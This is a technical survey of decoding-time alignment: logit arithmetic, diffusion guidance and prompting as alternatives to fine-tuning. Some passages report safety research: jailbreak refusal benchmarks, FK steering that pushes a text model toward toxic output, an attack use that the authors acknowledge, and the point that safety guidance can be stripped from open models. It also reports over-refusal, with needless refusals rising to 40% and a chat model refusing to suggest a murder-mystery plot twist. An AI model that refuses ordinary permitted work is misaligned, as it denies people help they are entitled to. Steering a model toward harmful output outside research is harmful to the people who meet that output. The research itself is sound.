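Negative values of λ undo tuning and go past the reference model. Researchers now use them to look for rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses them to raise the rate of failures that fine-tuning has suppressed, so that they are common enough to study. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses logit differences to identify what a model's developers fine-tuned it to do, and cites a section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on amplifying such differences.

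Researchers have also applied the arithmetic beyond ordinary text. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, steering a protein model away from a copy fine-tuned on toxic proteins. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) adapts the small pair's log-ratio to flow models, which turn random noise into images or other data. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in image generation, also uses the difference between two predictions.

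### Different vocabularies and hidden logits

Adding logits requires the models to share a vocabulary, because token number 500 may stand for different text in another model. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. Their program lists the token sequences that fit the text so far, groups them by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group.

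One experiment used a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B, a base model. On school mathematics, the combination scored 76.6%, compared with 55.3% for the large model and 51.9% for the small tuned one. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for the large model and 35.2% for the small tuned one. The large model's score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so much of this gain probably came from learning how to present an answer. On open-ended instructions, the combination only matched the small tuned model, with a win rate of 33.5%.

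Zhang and colleagues used a cruder mapping that pairs each token with the token spelled most like it in the other vocabulary. Their small Qwen model still improved models from three other families, one of them by 25.9 percentage points on a set of math problems.

Access to logits is a harder limit because it depends on the company that runs the model. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned only the 100 most likely tokens, which was enough for DExperts to cut the chance that at least one of 25 generated texts was toxic from 51.5% to 11.1%. The interface for GPT-3.5 returned only five tokens and could not continue a partial answer, so proxy-tuning worked only on multiple-choice questions. Small models trained on relevant news articles raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

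### Lending safety to a specialised model

Fine-tuning for a field such as medicine or finance can weaken a model's refusals. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed ALIGNBEAM to restore them with a small safety-tuned model, or anchor, that may use another vocabulary. At each step, the program converts the anchor's 50 most likely tokens to text and then into the specialised model's tokens. If a piece of text corresponds to a single token, its new weight is

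α·p_anchor + (1−α)·p_specialist

With α = 0.5, a token with 60% probability under the anchor and 2% under the specialised model has a weight of 31% before rescaling. The program drops text that needs several tokens, and this happens in about 12% of cases when the models come from different families.

ALIGNBEAM doesn't subtract an untuned version of the anchor, so the anchor's weaker knowledge can also affect the answer. To limit this, it usually mixes the two models only for the first six tokens. It starts three candidate answers this way, lets the specialised model finish them and returns the one that a small language model rates safest.

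Across five models, the average share of harmful requests refused rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench. Accuracy, measured with a single candidate, fell by only 0.4 percentage points on mathematics and on medical questions. The next table compares methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model without safety tuning. Llama Guard is a separate model that screens finished responses. The last column shows results on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

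| Method | AdvBench refused | HarmBench refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| Fixed opening words | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.6% |
| ALIGNBEAM | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% |

Forcing every answer to begin with fixed words worked about as well as ALIGNBEAM, which fits the finding that most of the benefit came from the first three mixed tokens. Controlling only the first few tokens can fail later in the answer. A mathematics model refused and then answered the harmful request anyway, until Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate attacks, the average refusal rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%.

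These figures come from counting stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses some refusals and includes responses where the model refuses but then complies. Separate judge models also found large gains on AdvBench and HarmBench and only a small one on WildJailbreak. The anchor's excessive caution carried over too. On XSTest, another test of needless refusals, Llama's rate rose from 5.6% to 40.0%.

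With three candidates, ALIGNBEAM takes about five times as long as the unmodified model. With a single candidate and no judge, it takes about twice as long as the unmodified model and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain.

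## The case from image generation, where guided sampling is standard

Image generators use the kind of arithmetic that proxy-tuning applies to language models. At each step, they make two predictions and exaggerate the difference between them. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that almost all modern text-to-image models do this, because images sampled without it tend to be incoherent and fail to match parts of the prompt.

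### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t·x₀ + √(1−a_t)·ε

The share a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so the last x_t is almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise, often for 100 steps or more. Some samplers, such as DDPM, also add a little fresh noise at each step, while the deterministic sampler DDIM adds none, so its starting noise alone determines the image.

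Each prediction also gives an estimate of the finished image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1−a_t)·ε_predicted)/√a_t

For a pixel with value 1.0, a predicted noise of 1 and an a_t of 0.64, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. The estimate approximates the average of all the images that x_t could still become, so it is blurry at first and sharpens later.

### Guidance with a classifier

The score, ∇log p(x_t), is the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image more probable fastest. It equals −ε_predicted/√(1−a_t), so a model that predicts noise also supplies the score. For a condition c, such as the label "corgi", Bayes' rule gives p(x_t|c) = p(x_t)·p(c|x_t)/p(c). Taking logarithms and then gradients removes p(c), which does not depend on x_t:

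∇log p(x_t|c) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(c|x_t)

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier on noisy images to supply the last term, which they multiplied by a scale s. The target at each noise level is then p(x_t)·p(c|x_t)^s, the tilted distribution for the reward log p(c|x_t) with β = 1/s.

A scale of 1 was not enough, although by Bayes' rule it should have been. The classifier gave the finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look like it. The table shows results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. FID measures the distance between the generated images and the real ones, so lower is better.

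| Model | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Strong guidance made individual images more convincing but halved the recall of the model trained with labels. The best results came from combining guidance with training on labels.

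### Guidance without a classifier

Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it, so scores that depend on an image classifier might rise without the pictures getting better. Ho and Salimans (2022) tested this in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* by removing the classifier. They trained one network with and without labels by hiding the label in a random share of the examples. Hiding 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and hiding 50% worked worse.

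By Bayes' rule, p(c|x_t) is proportional to p(x_t|c)/p(x_t), so the classifier's gradient is the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. In terms of predicted noise, the rule becomes

ε_guided = ε(x_t) + w·(ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t))

At w = 0 the condition has no effect, and w = 1 is ordinary conditional sampling. Larger values extrapolate beyond the conditional prediction. If the unconditional prediction for a pixel is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.3, a common default of w = 7.5 gives 0.95. Decoding-time realignment has the same form, with λ replacing w, the reference model replacing the unconditional prediction, and the tuned model replacing the conditional one.

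On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, the best FID was 2.43, at w = 1.3, compared with 7.27 without guidance. (Ho and Salimans number their weights one lower.) At w = 5, FID had worsened to 21.5, but the Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier can confidently recognise and does not measure variety within a class, had risen from 82 without guidance to 421. So the trade-off did not depend on attacking a classifier. *Generative Models* (2026) offers a reason why the newer method usually looks better: a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, whereas a conditional model has to account for the whole image.

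Classifier-free guidance requires two passes through the network per step. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compensate, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 of classifier guidance.

### Why the result is not the tilted distribution

At any one noise level, the guided score is the score of a tilted distribution, p(x_t|c)^w·p(x_t)^(1−w). To sample finished images from the tilted distribution, however, the program would need the scores obtained by tilting the distribution of clean images and then adding noise. Guidance adds the noise first and tilts the distribution at each noise level separately, which gives a different result. Guided decoding has a similar problem when it tilts the distribution of each token rather than that of the whole text.

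Bradley and Nakkiran worked out a case where every distribution is a bell curve centred on zero. The unconditional variance is 2 and the conditional variance is 1. The tilted distribution then has variance 2/(w+1), while DDPM gives (2 − 2^(2−2w))/(2w−1) and DDIM gives 2^(1−w).

| w | Tilted distribution | Guided DDPM | Guided DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

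The two samplers agree without guidance, but at w = 7.5 DDIM produces about a twentieth of the intended variance, so its samples vary far less than the formula for the tilt implies.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact distribution that deterministic samplers produce, which is the tilted distribution multiplied by a penalty. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the two scores, summed along the path from noise to image. Its exponent includes the factor w(w−1)/2, which is 1 at w = 2 and about 24 at w = 7.5. In the bell-curve example, the scores differ most far from zero, so the penalty removes the tails.

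Soft best-of-n converges to the tilted distribution for images as it does for text. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) show in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that it is enough to draw candidates from the conditional model and pick one with probability proportional to p(c|x)^(w−1).

Guidance may be useful even if it misses that target. People adopted it because the images looked better, and a theory of what it samples came later. Bradley and Nakkiran proved that, with very small steps, guided DDPM alternates between ordinary conditional denoising and random moves toward a sharpened distribution with weight 2w−1, which is 14 when w = 7.5.

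### Steering by an arbitrary reward

Classifier-free guidance can only strengthen a condition that the model learned in training. To steer by another reward, such as a model of human taste, a program must score images that are still mostly noise, but most reward models were trained only on clean ones. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) instead scores x̂₀, the estimate of the clean image. The method backpropagates through the diffusion model to get the gradient of that score with respect to x_t, then adds the gradient to the noise prediction.

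This approximation is cruder than the one in controlled decoding. Universal guidance averages the possible finished outputs and computes the reward of that average, whereas controlled decoding averages the rewards of the outputs themselves. For example, if a noisy picture could still become either a black square or a white one, universal guidance scores a grey square, which may get no reward even if both finished squares would get a high one.

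Bansal and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available text-to-image models. They left the text prompt empty and used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, as the reward. In side-by-side examples, the images were comparable to those the model makes from an ordinary prompt. Rewards based on face recognition, object detection and segmentation maps also worked without retraining. But the method often left visible artefacts, and weakening the guidance did not reliably remove them. To fix this, they added noise back after each step and repeated the step, eight times in the CLIP test.

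Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a related limit in *FreeDoM*. Their similar method satisfied conditions on faces within 100 steps, but with a model trained on all of ImageNet it often produced images unrelated to the condition. They also went back and repeated steps, but only in the middle of the process, because the early estimates are too blurred to guide sampling and little can change by the end.

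Other methods need no gradients. The simplest is to search over starting noise, which is best-of-n when the sampler is deterministic. The search can also try small variations on the best starting noise found so far. SVDD, the method in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (2024), draws several candidates for the next, slightly cleaner state at each denoising step, estimates the value of each, and selects among them. This is close to blockwise best-of-K, with a denoising step as the block. The reward can be any program, including a physical simulation of how well a molecule binds to a protein.

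### Particles against tuned models

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential Monte Carlo to whole images. In its method, Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, the particles are partly denoised images, which the program resamples at a few steps according to the reward of x̂₀. Several ways of weighting the particles lead to the same target. One favours particles whose reward has risen since the last check. Another uses the highest reward each particle has reached so far, which avoids penalising a particle that reaches the maximum early and cannot improve further.

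The main test used ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the reward, with β = 0.1 and four particles. At that β, a half-point lead in reward multiplies a particle's weight by about 148. The program returned the highest-scoring image, so it was searching for high reward more than sampling faithfully. GenEval measures whether images match their prompts, and HPS is a second preference model. The tuned models are versions trained with Diffusion-DPO, which adapts DPO to image generators.

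| Model and method | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.187 | 0.245 |
| with Diffusion-DPO | 0.467 | 0.343 | 0.255 |
| with best-of-4 | 0.524 | 0.737 | 0.265 |
| with FK steering | 0.546 | 0.898 | 0.263 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 |
| with Diffusion-DPO | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
| with best-of-4 | 0.635 | 1.236 | 0.296 |
| with FK steering | 0.649 | 1.298 | 0.302 |

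Plain best-of-4 sampling already beat the tuned models on GenEval, so most of the gain over them came from generating four images. Steering added one or two more points. The ImageReward comparison is biased toward both inference-time methods, because they selected for that score and none of the tuned models trained on it. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 tuned by reinforcement learning on a different reward scored no higher on GenEval than the original (0.437 against 0.441).

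With steering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) also scored higher on GenEval than the tuned SDXL (2.6 billion), 0.629 to 0.581, and took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.5. Tuning still helped, since steering the Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 0.575, more than steering or tuning alone. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the same approach to flow models.

### Steering away from unsafe images

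Guidance can push an image away from a concept as well as toward one. A negative prompt describes what the user does not want, and its prediction takes the place of the unconditional one:

ε(x_t, c_unwanted) + w·(ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, c_unwanted))

This plays the same role as the anti-expert in DExperts, but it uses one model with two prompts instead of two models. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the unconditional prediction and adds a third prediction based on a fixed description of unsafe content. Where the prompt is drawing the image toward that content, the sampler subtracts part of the difference between the unsafe and unconditional predictions. It changes little elsewhere, so harmless prompts should produce nearly the same images as they would without it.

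Both methods depend on how well the model has learned the unwanted concept, so they offer little protection against harmful images that the description does not cover. The correction is only a few lines of sampling code, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can delete them.

Steering a model toward harmful outputs can help developers study rare failures. Singhal and colleagues tried this with MDLM, a small diffusion model for text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Only 0.3% of its ordinary outputs were toxic. Best-of-8 raised the rate to 3.7%, and FK steering with eight particles raised it to 53.4%. Better intermediate scores raised it to 64.7%, or 51.7% as measured by a second classifier not used for steering. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the same method.

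### Saturated colours and lost variety

Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided images had saturated colours, and that variety within a class shrank as the guidance strength w rose. They warned that this loss of variety could do harm in deployed models where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

Optimising a separate reward model can fail in less visible ways. When Singhal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with gradients of ImageReward, its ImageReward score rose from 0.187 to 0.668, but its GenEval score rose only from 0.44 to 0.45 and its HPS score did not change. One would expect this if the gradients mostly raised the ImageReward score without improving the images. FK steering without gradients improved all three scores and took 8 seconds instead of 20. Resampling can also reduce variety. Weighting particles by their highest reward so far matched prompts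 better than weighting them by improvement, but left the particles more alike. SVDD goes further by continuing only from the best candidate at each step.

Most remedies for classifier-free guidance vary its strength over time. Some methods that *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) describes keep guidance weak at first, when the broad layout forms, or switch it on only within a middle range of noise levels. The paper's own method makes an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds some noise and removes it again with guidance. Jiang and Ma derive a schedule from their formula:

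w(t) = 1 + C·(w̄ − 1)·(1−a_t)·√a_t / b(t)

Here w̄ is the nominal strength, C is a constant and b(t) is the rate at which noise enters at step t. That rate varies about a hundredfold, so constant guidance acts mostly on the noisiest steps. Dividing by b(t) corrects for this. The other two factors weaken guidance when the image is nearly all noise and when it is nearly finished. On three Stable Diffusion models, the schedule reduced saturation at high strengths and gave a better balance between variety and quality.

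### What carries over to text

Selection, resampling and combining two predictions arithmetically all work on text. Gradients suit text less well than images because pixel values can be changed slightly, while a point halfway between two words is usually not a word. In text, a gradient can therefore only help choose which token to try, as in GGRO.

The bigger difference is that, halfway through denoising, an image model already has an estimate of the entire picture, which an ordinary reward model can score. A language model that writes from left to right has only the first half of its answer at that point, and the reward models that Nikulkov tested performed close to chance on such partial answers.

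Even with images, steering is weaker when it relies on the ready-made estimate, x̂₀. Singhal and colleagues steered an unlabelled ImageNet model toward a chosen class. When they used a classifier that scored x̂₀, the images had an average probability of 0.59 to 0.65 of belonging to that class. With a classifier trained on noisy images, the average rose to 0.88.

Text diffusion models narrow the gap between text and image generation because they revise a whole passage at once. *FluxLite* (2026) extends Feynman–Kac control to discrete diffusion models, which work directly on tokens. Singhal and colleagues steered two text diffusion models toward fluency, using GPT-2 as the reward and a larger GPT-2 to measure perplexity. On SSD-LM, which works with continuous values, four particles lowered perplexity from 23.2 to 11.0, slightly better than best-of-8 at 11.2. On MDLM, which is discrete, four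 particles lowered it from 85.3 to 49.0, but best-of-8 lowered it further, to 46.9.

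## The case for prompts and examples in place of tuning

Prompting changes only the model's input. The developer places a fixed context C, such as instructions or sample conversations, before the user's request x, and the model samples from π_ref(y|C, x) instead of π_ref(y|x). This requires no reward model or second language model. Supporters argue that pretraining data already contains many helpful answers, so a base model can act as an assistant once the context makes clear what kind of text comes next.

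Without such a context, a base model often treats an instruction as text to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the base version of Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, as a current example.

### Fourteen sample conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested prompting at Anthropic a year before ChatGPT appeared. Two of them wrote a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They then wrote about 200 test items, most of them on helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, in which the model had to choose the better response. The prompt raised accuracy, especially for larger models (the largest had 52 billion parameters). Harmlessness scores also rose, although the assistant in the conversations never refused a request.

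Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but with it, toxicity seemed to fall as size increased. On programming problems, the prompt made small models perform worse but helped models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

A long prompt uses up context and computation on every request. To avoid this, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a copy of the model, p_θ, to behave as if the prompt were present. It minimises

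KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

over a large collection of ordinary text X, where p₀ is the original model. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself has a different effect. If C is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model with C in its context expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on C merely expects to see lists like it. In conversation, contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

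Askell and colleagues considered prompting a baseline and did not expect it to fully align a model. A prompted model imitates the kind of text it was trained on, so it may sound honest while falsely implying that it can book a flight.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time.

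This is evidence that a little tuning can have a large effect, but it doesn't show whether a prompt could do the same without changing the weights.

### Which tokens tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned model answer a question by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer up to that point, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

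In an answer to a question about who created Superman, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model followed the words "two American comic book" with "artists" at 48% probability and "writers" at 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%. "Artists" ranked third in the base model, so the position counted as marginal.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, with 5% to 8% of positions shifted. The shifted tokens mostly expressed style, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or caution, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words rarely shifted. The two models also differed most at the start of an answer, which fits the finding that ALIGNBEAM got most of its benefit from the first three tokens it mixed.

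However, the base model in this test always continues text written by the tuned model. It may correctly predict what comes after "Thank you for asking! The" and still never open an answer that way. The count also gives every token equal weight. In a 200-token answer, 7% is 14 tokens, and one incorrect digit can make a calculation wrong.

### Three examples in a fixed style

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt, which they named URIAL. It begins with a short description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from Llama 2's instructions, followed by three questions and answers. The questions are about common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. In the last answer, the assistant declines, expresses sympathy and suggests legal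 remedies.

The answers open with a greeting. The two longer ones also number their points and end by inviting further questions. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so a server can process it once and reuse the result.

GPT-4 rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, answers to 800 ordinary instructions for five qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful instructions. The table gives the averages over all six ratings.

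| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 2.90 | – | 3.33 |
| Plain examples | 3.18 | – | – |
| Examples retrieved for each question | 3.72 | – | – |
| URIAL | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| Official tuned model | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, URIAL beat the official tuned versions and scored close to GPT-4's 4.80. Examples in a good style helped more than examples chosen for their relevance from a pool of 800,000. People compared 100 pairs of answers and preferred Mistral with URIAL in 20% of them and the tuned Mistral in 9%, and called the rest ties.

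Tuning sometimes made a model's answers worse. The tuned Mistral model wrongly said that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL answered correctly. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

However, ratings of clarity and engagement favour the style used in URIAL's examples. Lin and colleagues also did not recommend the prompt as a general replacement for tuning, which they thought might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

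### Where URIAL falls short

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models with MT-Bench, a test in which the model answers a question and then a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
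|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won only on first answers, and only with two models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model gained 1.59 points on first answers, while the base model with URIAL gained 0.10. These scores are evidence against Lin and colleagues' suggestion that tuning matters less as base models improve.

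Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. With these settings, the Mistral v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on temperature. URIAL's score held up except at temperature 1 with no top-p limit, and the tuned model's score hardly changed at any setting.

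Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the written rules from the prompt. This made no clear difference, so the prompt's effect came from its three examples. The next table shows first-answer scores when they altered those examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
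| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete pairs, so the models could already connect a question to an answer and mainly needed examples of what an answer looks like. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same with fine-tuning in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. Training on responses without their instructions produced a model that followed instructions, and so did training on a narrow task such as writing poetry. They even got this behaviour without tuning the pretrained model, by multiplying its probabilities by those of a small language model made of hand-written rules.

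### More examples, or tuning on the same ones

To see whether more than three examples would help further, Zhao and colleagues added random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers. First-answer scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, although Llama 3.1 had room for more than 200.

Choosing the examples worked better. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best and repeated the search twice. This raised Llama 3.1's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. But they had picked the examples that scored well on MT-Bench. On a different test, AlpacaEval 2.0, the same prompt raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

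Follow-up answers got worse as the number of examples grew, probably because each example ended after one exchange. Extending URIAL's three examples to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original three and adding three two-exchange examples from SkillMix under a separate heading raised it to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned model.

The fairest comparison gives both methods the same data. With Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning on SkillMix did about equally well on first answers up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better beyond that. With Llama 3.1, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, even though its training examples also had only one exchange each. Prompting is therefore nearly as good as fine-tuning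 for a developer who has a few dozen good examples and whose users ask single questions, but it is considerably worse for a conversational assistant.

### Can the base model give the same answers?

A prompt may fail to bring out an ability that the base model has. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, checked whether the base model could produce the tuned model's answers. On questions about controversial topics, URIAL raised the helpfulness of Llama 2 7B from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. The chat model's answers were twice as long as URIAL's and often combined points that the base model made only across several samples.

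When Lake and colleagues added hints about the content of the answer, the base model's responses were as similar to the tuned model's responses as those were to one another. They take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The result is good evidence that the base model already covers the tuned model's responses. The method is less useful as a substitute for tuning, because it assumes access to the tuned model's own answers.

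Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis so that researchers can measure it. Let θ be a model's weights and T_δ the job of reaching score δ on a task T. The complexity of the job is the length of the shortest program that does it with access to the model:

C(T_δ|θ) = min{length(P) : score of P with θ ≥ δ}

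The program used to adapt a model may contain a prompt, training data or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that short programs are enough for many hard tasks. Without adaptation, none of three pretrained models solved more than 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%.

Most of the shortest programs were prompts, including URIAL, and they brought only modest gains. Programs that contained training data did better, and the longest programs on the curve contained added weights. Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. After full post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the scores. This could be partly because the developers had included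 training data for both tests in post-training.

These results support the new form of the hypothesis more than they support prompting. A few hundred kilobytes is tiny compared with the terabytes used in pretraining, but it is far more than URIAL's thousand tokens. The measure also excludes the data and computation used to find a short program.

### What recent base models have already read

When Askell and colleagues wrote their prompt, no pretraining data could contain conversations with ChatGPT. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. Some developers add such material on purpose. A commenter on the post *Base LLMs refuse too* quotes a statement that Qwen models help to synthesise pretraining data. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns ordinary pretraining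 documents into questions and answers, with about 300 billion tokens of them in its larger dataset.

This may help explain why base models now differ so much. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every question even without a template, while Llama and DeepSeek base models did better with one. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes Qwen3's base output as orderly and detailed, and Llama 3's as prone to loops and to echoing the prompt. But even a Qwen model can fail if the prompt has the wrong form. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote gibberish when the prompt contained the chat format's special markers, and needed plain text instead.

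If the pretraining data already includes assistant dialogue, a successful prompt still shows that the model doesn't need a separate tuning stage, but not that ordinary web text is enough to teach the behaviour.

### Style, knowledge and refusal

Prompts reproduce some effects of tuning better than others. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 base models, with and without URIAL, to the chat versions.

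| Test | 7B base | 7B URIAL | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B URIAL | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 3.7% | 4.9% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 41% | 68% | 23% | 50% | 71% |
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 66% | 7% | 0% | 80% | 5% | 0% |

URIAL closed about 90% of the gap on harmful requests at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On mathematics, it closed 6% of the gap at the smaller size and 43% at the larger.

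To measure how much of tuning is style, Chen and colleagues froze the base model and trained only its final layer to imitate the chat model. This removed all the harmful answers and recovered, on average, 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. On a problem that required adding $204, $160 and $330, the adjusted model set out the steps just as the chat model did but gave a total of $894 instead of $694. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be easy to bring out even if the final layer can't access it, and they found shorter programs that scored higher.

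Factual knowledge seems to change little during tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied hidden states from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, to see which positions and layers changed the model's true-or-false judgment. The resulting maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

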